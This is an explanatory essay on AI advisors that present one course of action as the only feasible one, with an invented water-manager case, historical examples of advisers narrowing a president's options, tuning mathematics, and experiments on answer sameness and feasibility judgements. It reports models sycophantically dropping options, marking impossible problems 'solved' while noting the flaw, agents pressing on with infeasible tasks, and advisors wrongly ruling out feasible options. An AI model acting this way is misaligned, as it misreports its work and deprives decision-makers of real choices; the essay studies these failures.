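# AI Advisors That Present a Single Course of Action as the Only Feasible One

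## What it means to present one option as the only feasible one

People who run companies, public services and households now ask AI systems, mostly large language models, what they should do, and many act on the answer. Such a system can mislead them by describing one course of action as the only possible one when others would also work. Even if everything it says about that course is true, including the cost and timetable, the answer misleads because it omits the alternatives or wrongly rules them out. Few studies measure this behaviour as a whole. Most of the evidence concerns a part of it, such as how confidently models word their answers or how readily people follow the advice.

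Here, an *advisor* is an AI system that someone asks what to do. The *decision-maker* is the person or body that asks for the advice and makes the decision, and the *option set* is the list of courses of action the decision-maker considers. An option is *feasible* if it is possible within the stated limits of law, money, time and means, even if it is unattractive or likely to fail.

### The water manager

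In an invented example, a town's water manager has three years to bring a contaminant below a new legal limit. The town has four feasible options: build a new treatment plant, retrofit the old one with new filters, buy clean water from a neighbouring town, or drill a new well and blend its water into the existing supply until the mixture meets the limit. Two other ideas sound reasonable but would not work. The law does not allow an extension, and filters in people's homes would not count because the limit applies to the water in the mains.

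The manager describes the situation to an advisor, which says that a new plant is the only feasible course. It dismisses the retrofit, the extension and the household filters as unworkable, and it never mentions the neighbour or the well.

The advisor is right that the plant would do the job, and right to rule out the extension and the household filters. The advisor is wrong to rule out the retrofit, but a manager who checks either of the other two dismissals will find it correct and will then have some reason to believe this one.

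### Recommending a course and ruling out the rest

"Build the plant" is a recommendation. It implies that the plant is better than the alternatives on some weighing of cost, delay and risk. The manager can accept every fact behind it and still disagree, perhaps because the town cares more about low water bills than about owning its supply.

An *only-option claim* states or clearly implies that no course but the recommended one is feasible, as in "Only the plant can be built." This is a much stronger claim than a recommendation because it covers every other course, including those nobody has thought of. A single working alternative refutes it, but the manager has to know of that alternative first. The claim also presents a question of values as one of fact. The town should decide whether independence from the neighbour is worth higher bills, but it will not see that it has this choice if it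 believes the plant is its only option. That belief also weakens its bargaining position, since a manager who knows the town could buy water from the neighbour can press the plant's builder for a lower price.

The philosopher Daniel Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, sets out what a rational choice requires in terms that make the loss precise. A person needs justified beliefs about four things: what the options are, which outcomes each could lead to, how probable those outcomes are, and how much value each would bring. On the standard theory the person then works out an expected value for each option,

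EV(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × V(outcome),

multiplying the value V of each possible outcome by its probability P and adding up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. An option outside the set never gets a total. The manager may judge every probability and value correctly and still do no more than confirm that the plant beats nothing.

Villiger also gives a reason not to demand complete lists. Searching takes time, so it is rational to stop once taking the best option found so far is worth more than looking further. Settling for an AI system's shortlist can therefore be sensible. He concedes that people usually do not know the quantities this rule requires. An only-option claim does harm here because it implies that further searching would bring nothing, whereas a plain recommendation does not imply how much it would bring. Villiger's defence of shortlists also assumes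 that the AI system draws correct conclusions from the data it has and that users can roughly judge its accuracy, neither of which the water manager can count on.

An advisor can present an option as the only feasible one without using the word "only", as in "The town will have to build a new plant." Advice that mentions only one option without ruling out others is harder to classify, and much depends on whether a reasonable reader would conclude that there are no others. Sometimes only one option is feasible, and the advisor should say so. US regulators have had to consider when medical software may properly give a single recommendation.

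### Omission, false infeasibility and decoys

An advisor can shrink the set of options in three ways. The simplest is *omission*, in which the advisor never mentions a feasible option. Nothing in the text shows that the neighbour's water and the new well have been omitted, so only a reader who already knows the subject would notice. No advisor can list every option, so omission is a matter of degree. It matters most when the missing option is a serious contender or when the advisor has said the list is complete.

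In *false infeasibility*, the advisor calls a feasible option infeasible, as it does with the retrofit. Unlike with omission, the manager sees the option named and can ask an engineer about it. But false infeasibility is worse than omission when the manager already has the retrofit in mind, because the manager may drop it after the advisor rules it out, but would still have it in mind if the advisor hadn't mentioned it.

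A *decoy option* is an alternative listed in so weak a form that nobody would choose it. The advisor's answer to the water manager contains none, but it would if the advisor had recommended the plant and listed, for comparison, only buying the neighbour's water and bringing it in by tanker truck, at many times the cost of a pipe. The answer would then seem to compare two courses while leaving out the sensible version of the neighbour option. Some decoys are *dominated options*, meaning that another available option is better on at least one count and at least as good on all the others. An example is the same plant on a more expensive site that has no other advantage. The tanker option is a decoy but is not dominated, because it could start next month.

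Counting the options in an answer is a poor check on it because some may be decoys. A better measure is *coverage*, the share of the feasible options that the advisor presents as open to the decision-maker. For the water manager, coverage is one in four. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that people choosing a career or way of life can have plenty of options and still lack a real choice if an AI system has already determined which futures look realistic, risky or worth attempting. The argument is philosophical rather than experimental, and it concerns decisions in which people are still working out what they want. The water manager's goal is fixed by law, which makes the narrowing of options easier to define and check.

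### What "infeasible" does not mean

People say that something "can't be done" when they mean that it would be expensive or that the council would hate it. In advice, the difference matters. If the retrofit would cost more than the plant over thirty years, it is costly, but it is infeasible only if the price exceeds what the town has or can borrow. Buying from the neighbour may be unpopular, but the council can still vote for it. The well is risky if the ground might yield less water than the survey suggests. An option that will probably fail should stay on the list, with a low probability in the sum above.

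Cost, popularity, risk and likelihood are all matters of degree, and the decision-maker has to weigh them against one another. An option that is infeasible is left out of that comparison. An advisor that describes an expensive option as impossible has therefore made the tradeoff for the decision-maker without telling anyone.

Some cases are borderline. If the well had a one-in-fifty chance of getting its permit in time, many engineers would call it infeasible and few people would object, though stating the odds would be more useful. Limits can also change, as when the council raises a budget. A claim that an option is infeasible is therefore complete only if it names the limit the option would break, because the decision-maker may be the one person able to change that limit.

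### Human advisors did this first

For *Surprising but true* (1999), Paul Nutt, a professor of management at Ohio State University, studied 356 decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, including companies, public agencies and non-profits. He interviewed the people responsible, reconstructed the steps they had taken, and followed each decision for two years to see whether the organisation put it to use. Managers developed more than one option in under 20% of the decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the rest. In 63% of the cases, managers worked with a solution they already had, and organisations fully adopted only 41% of those solutions.

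In one of Nutt's cases, an air-conditioning manufacturer took up another firm's idea for a solar heat pump during an energy crisis. The pump needed a component called a heat wheel, and the manufacturer spent eight years looking for a material to make it from without finding one. The chief executive did not try to redesign the pump without the wheel or look for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently, and gave up only when energy became cheaper. In a later book, *Why Decisions Fail*, Nutt writes that decision makers "often jump on the first idea that comes along". He puts this down to time pressure, fear of the unknown and the wish to look decisive.

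Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation used it, so a completed merger counted even if a different merger would have been better. The study is also observational, and managers who developed several options may have had more time or better staff, which could explain part of the gap between 56% and 70%. Retellings do not always match the paper. *Rethinking out of the box*, from the business school IMD, says Nutt found a single alternative in seven out of ten decisions, and that more than half of those failed. His earlier paper on 168 decisions, *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (1993), reached a similar conclusion, describing the imposition of a ready-made solution as "widely used and seldom successful". All of this evidence concerns how many options people consider, not advice from machines.

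Nutt's managers mostly narrowed their own choices. Advisors can also narrow someone else's, and a well-documented case is the American review of strategy in Afghanistan in 2009. The journalist Bob Woodward (2010), in *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan*, reported that President Obama had spent two months asking his military advisers for a range of options and felt that they were steering him towards one. *Woodward*, a blog post at Outside the Beltway, has a longer extract describing the meeting of 11 November, where there were four options. Everyone present had acknowledged that two were not close to feasible, and the other two were variations on a single plan to send 40,000 more troops. "You have given me one option," Obama said. By the same account, Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had not wanted to show the president another plan, from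 Vice President Biden and Mullen's own deputy, that needed only 20,000 troops. The case therefore includes an attempted omission as well as two options that served as decoys, whether or not anyone intended them to.

In the Miller Center's *Mike Mullen Oral History, interview 1*, Mullen agrees that the president pressed him for more options. He says that the White House had set a mission, that there were two or three ways to carry it out, and that anyone who wanted fewer troops had to change the mission. He may well be right about what was feasible within those limits. But the president had the power to change the mission, and to decide whether to do so he needed to see what a smaller one would look like. Mullen also recalls the commander in Afghanistan telling him that he needed 80,000 troops, a number that was "going to be impossible for this administration". That was a forecast of what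 the president would accept, and it does not establish whether the army could have found the troops.

Advisors can also present a single option in good faith. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) traces the friction between American presidents and the military to training and procedure. Officers learn to bring a president one worked-out plan, their "best military advice", and they expect a clear goal before they start planning. But presidents cannot settle on a goal until they know the resources and risks each option would involve.

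At other times officials have used decoys on purpose. In January 2020 a US air strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. The New York Times, as quoted in Dawn's *Bush, Obama rejected option to kill Soleimani*, reported that military officials had put the killing on a list for President Trump without expecting him to choose it, and that the Pentagon had often offered presidents "improbable options" to make others more palatable. According to Business Insider, the other options were strikes on Iranian ships, missile facilities or allied militias. Trump first chose to strike the militias, and later chose to kill Soleimani. Three former officials, Friend, Karlin and DeJonge Schulman, argued in The Washington Post's *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* (2020) that bad options should never reach a president. Killing Soleimani was an extreme option and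 the tanker truck a feeble one, but both were meant to make another option look better. The Soleimani decoy failed because the officials misjudged what Trump would refuse.

### How language models come to give advice

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust the model's billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next fragment of an enormous body of text from what came before. This gives the model its fluency and most of its knowledge, but does not yet make it a usable assistant. Developers then tune the model by training it on examples of good answers and asking people to compare different answers to the same request. They commonly use those comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and they adjust the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. Many developers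 now also use ratings from other AI systems and tasks whose solutions a computer can check.

Neither stage, as described, tests whether a list of options is complete. A person comparing two answers about the water supply would need to know about the well to mark an answer down for leaving it out. A model could therefore give narrow advice without anything like a motive, much as a staff procedure can. Experiments would be needed to find out how often this happens.

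Three more terms describe problems that can arise between a model and the person it advises. *Sycophancy* is fitting an answer to what the user seems to believe or want, at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a model is sycophantic if it drops the retrofit from its answer after the manager mentions that the mayor is keen on a new plant. Human advisors have the same weakness. Nutt observed that consultants who depend on repeat business find it hard to criticise what their clients say they want.

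*Calibration* is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. An advisor that claims to be 90% sure on a hundred occasions should be right on about ninety of them. An advisor that calls an option "the only feasible course" is claiming near certainty, so if it is well calibrated, it will very rarely be wrong when it uses the phrase.

*Over-reliance* is following advice when one's own judgement or another source would have led to a better decision. The manager over-relies by signing the contract for the plant when a phone call to the neighbouring town would have turned up a better option. Having the final say does not by itself prevent over-reliance. Ji cites earlier work in which people kept formal authority over a decision while the software's output weakened their judgement. Following good advice is not over-reliance, even if the person accepts it without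 thinking, so to measure over-reliance, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without the advisor and which decision was better.

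## How a model comes up with options, and which it leaves out

When the water manager asks a language model how to meet the new limit, the model writes an answer one fragment at a time, and the courses of action it includes become the manager's options. A model working from its own training has no list of options to draw on, unlike a search engine, which ranks existing pages. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call language models "emergent choice architects". A choice architect decides which alternatives to show a person who has to choose, how many to show and in what order. With a language model, this arrangement emerges from training, and nobody at the company that built the model decided to leave the new well out of the manager's answer.

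### Narrow questions get narrow answers

A manager who already leans towards a new plant may ask "Why do towns build new treatment plants?" instead of "How can a town meet the new limit?", and the first question will bring back mostly text about plants. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, that tested how often people slant their questions like this and how the answers affect their beliefs.

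In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, petrol prices and nuclear energy, and then wrote the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the slant of each term. The share of slanted terms ran from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. On every topic, people tended to slant their terms toward what they already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher (0.34) among 713 people who searched for the health effects of a food or drink they had picked because they were unsure about it. Only 8% of this group said they wanted to confirm what they believed, so most of the slanting seems to be unintentional.

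Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of slanted searches by assigning search terms at random. Across the six topics, 1,658 people searched Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and then gave their opinion. On every topic, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of the phrases they had been given. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a follow-up on caffeine, 251 people thought they were seeing the results of different searches, but all of them got the same balanced page. Their beliefs did not differ, which showed that the search results had changed people's minds, not the wording alone.

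Leung and Urminsky found the same effect with a chatbot when they showed 774 people an answer from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to one of two opposite questions. The groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart on petrol prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, even though every answer acknowledged the other side. The gap was about the same as with Google for petrol prices, larger for crime and much smaller for nuclear energy. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes these answers as about three paragraphs on the question as asked, followed by a brief caveat, and concludes that "adding a little caveat at the end is not enough". If that carries over to advice, a long account of the plant that ends with "other approaches may exist" will do little to make the manager look for them.

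These experiments measured whether people thought something was good or bad, but not how many courses of action they had in mind afterwards. Leung did tell Biz New Orleans, in *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, that search queries limit people's "exposure to a full range of options". The article's example is a shopper who searches for one brand and never sees its competitors. Asking about one treatment plant seems similar, but that is an extrapolation, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

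A narrow answer is often the right one, as when someone asks the height of the Eiffel Tower (Urminsky's example) or a manager asks what a plant costs. It becomes a problem when the manager treats it as a survey of the town's options. In Leung and Urminsky's studies, prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches did little, but changing the tool worked better. Microsoft's AI-assisted version of Bing turned some slanted queries into balanced ones, such as changing a question about why nuclear energy is dangerous into one about its risks and benefits. On the topics where it did so, the effect disappeared. Similarly, an advisor asked "Why build a plant?" could also answer the wider question of how to meet the limit.

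### How tuning squeezes out the second option

Even when a question is neutral, a model is more likely to suggest some options than others. A model that has only been through pretraining tends to reproduce what is common in its training text. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) explains both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models by this sensitivity to frequency. If engineers write about new plants far more often than about blending in water from a well, such a model is less likely to suggest the well.

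Tuning can make that disadvantage larger or smaller, and the usual mathematics shows how. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after tuning. The reward r(y) is the score from the second model, the one that predicts which answers people prefer. In the standard method, developers look for the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

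The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model has moved from the pretrained one, and the number β sets the penalty for moving. Putting the two sums together gives

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

The expression in the inner brackets does not add up to 1 over all answers, so divide it by its total, Z, and call the result π*. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. Tuning cannot change Z, and a divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible tuned model is therefore

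π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Suppose the pretrained model recommends the plant half the time and the retrofit half the time, the plant's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.2. The odds in favour of the plant become e^(1/0.2) = e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The tuned model recommends the plant 99.3% of the time and the retrofit 0.7%. The manager would have to ask about 150 times, on average, to get the retrofit once.

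A reward gap of 1 is not large. Developers commonly assume that a rater prefers one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which here means 73% of raters preferred the other option and 27% preferred the retrofit. Yet the retrofit appears in only 0.7% of the tuned model's answers. With β = 1, the tuned model would have matched the raters' split exactly. The odds before tuning also matter. With β = 0.2, an option that starts at 1% against 99% needs a reward about 0.92 higher to become equally likely. If the two rewards are equal, tuning doesn't change the odds set in pretraining.

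Real training departs from this ideal case because developers stop before reaching the optimum, the reward is only an estimate of what people like, and many companies now combine this method with others. More importantly, the formula applies to whole answers, whereas the manager cares about options, and one answer can contain several. If raters like answers that set out four courses of action, the same mathematics will concentrate probability on those answers. The derivation therefore explains why a model may give nearly the same answer repeatedly, but it does not show that the answer will contain few options.

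*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests why common answers may get higher rewards. People who compare answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, even when the answers are equally good. If that preference adds α log π₀(y) to the reward, the formula gives a tuned probability proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β, times a factor that depends on quality. When α equals β, the power is 2, and a split of 80 to 20 between two equally good answers becomes 94 to 6.

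Their remedy is to have the user ask for several answers, each with its probability, instead of one. A request for one answer tends to return the most common one, while a request for several also brings in less common ones. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was with a direct request. The manager could likewise ask for five ways to meet the limit, each with its probability, although more variety in poems and stories does not guarantee more workable engineering options.

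### How alike the answers are

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the similarity between pairs of answers, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Two models from the same family, Qwen, produced the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. A manager who consults a second model may therefore get much the same advice as the first one gave.

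Jiang and colleagues also compared 31,250 human judgements of answers, 25 for each item, with the scores of reward models, which supply the reward in the formula above. The scores matched the judgements less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model scores two answers differently when people consider them equally good, tuning can all but eliminate the lower-scoring one. Some of the drop in agreement, though, probably arises because correlations usually fall when a comparison includes only items with similar scores.

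Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

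Neither group knows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they paid people for. "Time is a river" is also one of the oldest human metaphors, so many people might well choose it too.

The most useful part of their work for advice is a count of ideas. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The other comparisons were much rarer and included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Most of these came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors, and five of the 15 models produced most of those answers. Of the 37 comparisons in the whole collection, 26 appeared only in answers that gave more than one.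 The models could produce less common ideas, but readers mostly saw them when a model gave several at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Across twelve topics, the most effective rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this increase could be due to chance.

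Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave models business decisions, which are closer to the water manager's problem than metaphors are, because a business strategy can be infeasible or lose money. Each decision was a choice between two strategies, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers' tasks or to support the workers. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina reports "thousands of simulations" in which the leading models almost uniformly picked the same fashionable strategies "regardless of context". In Fortune's *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, Rogelberg (2026) puts the number at 15,000 across seven models, and reports that the models often kept the same preference when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons first.

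The question in this experiment named both strategies, so the result shows that the models preferred one, not that they left the other out. The uniform choice does not prove that the advice was wrong, since one strategy may suit most of the companies described. However, the details of each case seem to have mattered little, which should worry a manager. When the question is open, a model with a strong preference may simply recommend its favourite and never mention the other strategy, but the experiment did not test this. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies, although the question asked for one.

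### Options a model has but does not mention

An advisor that leaves out the new well may have no usable knowledge of blending, which better information would fix. Or it may have the knowledge but not produce it in reply to that question, in which case a better question might be enough.

Malthouse and colleagues studied which brands AI models recommend to shoppers and which they leave out. They first listed competing brands, mostly from market data, so they could identify omissions. They then asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, repeating every request 40 times with web search switched off. All 240 lists of cordless drills named DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, which filled the five places and excluded brands such as Craftsman and Black+Decker. L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer never appeared in the lists of hiking jackets.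 A brand's prominence in consumers' minds did little to explain its place in the lists. Its online search volume was a better guide, but the researchers do not claim that searches cause recommendations.

The researchers followed up on two of the missing brands. First they described the brands' target buyers, such as a weekend hobbyist who needs a drill for home projects. Then they put language from the brands' own marketing into the request, though they did not expect any real shopper to write that way. The table shows the share of lists that included each brand.

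| What the request contained | Craftsman drills | L.L.Bean jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| A buyer's needs and circumstances | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| The brand's own marketing language | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models could connect both brands with the right products, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why the brands were missing. A limit of five names forces some omissions, and a shopper loses little if the five are good. Marketing language may also come close to naming the brand. Even so, the study is direct evidence that a model can leave out an option it is able to produce. The low figure for L.L.Bean is more troubling for advice, because the buyers in those requests described their needs in some detail and the brand still hardly appeared.

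The water manager is in a similar position. Asking about mixing water from two sources might get a good account of the new well, but only a manager who had already thought of blending would ask.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested whether models can produce good alternatives when simply asked for them. They used 307 moral dilemmas, each with two options. About half were human conflicts adapted from film plots, and the rest were situations an AI system might face. The researchers added two more options to each dilemma. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides. The other was a "reframed" alternative that changed the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone whose interests the original options ignored.

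Five people judged each dilemma, and the majority choice was one of the two added options in about 61% of cases. A person shown only the original two options would often have missed the one most people preferred. The added options also changed the choices of the 15 models, but who wrote them seemed to matter more to the models than to people. People chose an added option at almost the same rate whether a person (60.4%) or GPT-5 (62.2%) had written it. The models chose one 41.0% of the time when a person had written it and 82.0% when GPT-5 had.

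The human and GPT-5 additions belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. People's rates were nearly equal, so the dilemmas are less likely to explain all of it. Models may be responding to a style of writing that they share. If so, an advisor might undervalue a sound option that a person suggests in plain words, which would be a separate problem from failing to think of it.

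The wording of the prompt also affected how often models chose the added options. The main prompt told the models to consider whether each option was ethical, practical and likely to resolve the conflict. When Choi and colleagues tested a neutral prompt on 12 of the models, all 12 chose the added options less often. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell from 66.1% to 53.4%.

The researchers then had models write alternatives, and asked people to compare those from three of the models with the human-written ones. People generally preferred the models' alternatives. Human-written compromises won 29.3% of their comparisons, while those by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 won 57% to 58%. Among the reframed alternatives, GPT-5's won 67.7% overall and the human writers' won 23.7%.

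The models' reframed alternatives did less well when judged on feasibility. GPT-5's won only 43.8% of comparisons, about the same as the human ones at 43.0%. Qwen's won 33.8%, and Claude's won the most, at 59.3%. The model that was best at finding a new angle was therefore not the best at finding a feasible one. An alternative that exceeds a decision-maker's budget or breaks the law does not add to the options they can choose from.

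The comparison may also overstate the models' lead. The human writers were graduate students or graduates. They wrote in English, with a limit of about 30 words and a target of at least 15 dilemmas in roughly two hours. Some of the models' lead could come from more fluent prose. The judges assessed feasibility only by reading the alternatives, since nobody tried them.

This part of the study measured what models can do on request. Under one prompt, they had to propose a realistic compromise between the two existing options, and under another, a realistic new way of seeing the conflict. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a trial with 305 MBA students, also found that such help can lengthen a person's list of options. But the water manager asked only what the town should do. To learn how models usually behave, a researcher would have to give them the same dilemmas, ask only for advice, and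 count how often they offered a third option.

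## How alternatives get ruled out as infeasible

An AI advisor can identify the retrofit and still keep the water manager from considering it by labelling it infeasible. That label depends on several smaller judgements, and a mistake in any of them can rule out an option that would have worked.

### The steps of a feasibility judgement

To judge whether an option is feasible, an advisor should list the limits that apply and separate hard limits from preferences. It should then check the option against each hard limit and, if the option fails, look for a changed version that passes. Language models do not necessarily work this way, but the steps show where a judgement can go wrong.

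Suppose the town's water contains 40 units of the contaminant and the law will allow 10. Retrofitting the old plant with new filters is feasible, because they would remove 80% of the contaminant, leaving 8 units, and the work would take 30 of the 36 months available.

An advisor might reject an alternative by citing a limit that does not apply, such as a two-year deadline from another country's law. Models sometimes make assumptions without stating them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models by giving them a person's ranking of single items and asking which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking did not settle the question, the models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that was the bundle's only item and the other bundle had 20. They rarely mentioned that this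 choice relied on an assumption.

The advisor might also treat a preference as a hard limit. If the manager says that the council would rather not close the old plant during the work, and the retrofit needs a two-week closure, an advisor that reads "would rather not" as "cannot" will rule the retrofit out. Or the advisor might list the limits correctly but make a mistake when checking the retrofit against them. An older type of filter removes only 70% of the contaminant, which would leave 12 units, so an advisor that uses the older figure will conclude that the retrofit breaks the law.

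The remaining mistake is to give up too early. Perhaps the filters do not fit inside the old building, but the town could put them in a new shed beside it. "The retrofit" covers many designs, and the logic of the claim depends on that:

- The retrofit is feasible if at least one version meets every hard limit.
- The retrofit is infeasible only if every version breaks at least one hard limit.

One good design is enough to prove that the retrofit is feasible, but if a design fails, the advisor still needs a more general argument to rule out the rest.

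People who plan supply chains and timetables by computer face the same problem. *ORPilot* (2026), a paper on a tool that turns a written problem into a mathematical model, gives two reasons why a model may have no solution. If someone has misstated a limit, the tool should correct the model and try again. If the limits really conflict, it should find the smallest set that cannot all hold and explain the conflict to the user. The paper proposes these abilities as improvements and does not test them. For the water manager, the equivalent explanation would be "these filters do not fit in this building".

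Small errors also add up when an option has to meet many limits. Suppose the retrofit is feasible but must pass eight checks, and the advisor has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each one. If the errors are independent, the retrofit passes all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the advisor would reject about a third of such feasible options. Real errors may well occur together, in which case it would reject fewer.

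### Two ways to be wrong

A feasibility judgement can fail in either direction:

| | Advisor calls it feasible | Advisor calls it infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Option is feasible** | Correct (the new plant) | False infeasibility (the retrofit) |
| **Option is infeasible** | False feasibility | Correct (the legal extension, the household filters) |

Omission has no place in this table because an advisor that never mentions the new well has not stated a judgement about it.

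A test of feasibility judgments has to measure both how often a model accepts infeasible options and how often it rejects feasible ones (the *false-alarm rate*). Without the false-alarm rate, a model that called every option infeasible would get a perfect score.

Wrongly calling an option infeasible is also less likely to be discovered than wrongly calling one feasible. If the advisor wrongly says the law allows an extension, the manager will apply and the regulator will refuse. But if the advisor wrongly says the retrofit is infeasible, the manager has no reason to ask an engineer for a quote and may never find out.

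### Models often accept the impossible

In most tests, models wrongly judge something feasible more often than they wrongly judge it infeasible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair had a solution, and the other differed by a single value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The researchers checked every answer with two independent methods. They gave the problems to 14 models without warning them that some were impossible, and required each reply to end with "solved" or "cannot solve".

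Three models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Some older or smaller models rejected very few: Opus 4.8 rejected seven, Sonnet 5 three and Haiku 4.5 two. False alarms on the solvable problems were rare, with one exception. The result of a single run can be misleading. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in its first three runs but only 12 in a later one.

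Models sometimes noticed that a problem was impossible but accepted it anyway. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 accepted 12 impossible problems out of 90 in the first round. They stated the flaw in all 12 replies, and in 11 they went on to solve a corrected problem. In one case, a gauge showed the end of a beam moving down when the mechanics required it to lift. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge and marked the problem "solved". An engineer reading the reply would see that the gauge had been ignored, but software that read only the final label would not. Correcting the problem is similar to searching for a changed version, and it is useful as long as the reader learns that the original failed.

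In a follow-up, *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (2026), Yang and Wang controlled how far each design was from being possible. They used steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and turbine disks, which burst above a certain speed. In the main test, they gave 12 models 20 impossible beams, 18 impossible disks and an equal number of feasible designs of each type. Opus 5 rejected one of the impossible beams, Opus 4.8 none and Gemini 3.8 Flash two, even though some loads were 30% above the point of collapse. A few of Gemini's failures were calls that returned no answer. None of the three rejected any of the 38 feasible designs.

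Every model's typical error was 0.014% or less when the researchers asked only for the collapse load or burst speed, so poor arithmetic does not explain the result. An unstated assumption about the beam's middle support partly explains the result, because most of the impossible beams become feasible if the support is stronger than the researchers intended. But when the researchers stated the assumption, Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 impossible beams, and in 13 of those replies it stated that the load was too high.

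In the comparison most useful for advice, the researchers gave models a new set of designs and asked either for a full set of engineering results or only for a yes-or-no answer on whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. In the full-answer version shown here, they told models to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value.

| Model and designs | Impossible designs accepted in full answers | Impossible designs accepted when asked only about feasibility | Feasible designs rejected in full answers | Feasible designs rejected when asked only about feasibility |
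|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, beams and disks | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-6-Luna, disks | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 10 to 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The range for GPT-6-Luna covers all four full-answer versions. Opus 5 and Gemini could recognise every impossible design they had accepted, and GPT-6-Luna stopped rejecting feasible ones. A manager might therefore get a better judgement by asking whether each option can meet the stated limits before asking for a recommendation. The evidence covers three models and two kinds of object, each with a single numerical limit.

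AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also tend to continue with tasks they can't complete. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 impossible tasks with a method called FeasiGen, described in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* They had several models complete ordinary tasks with a fixed set of tools, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed those tools. They told nine models to check whether each task was feasible and to stop if a necessary tool was missing. Averaged over four collections of tasks, GPT-5.5 continued 23.5% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B, the worst performer, 73.9%.

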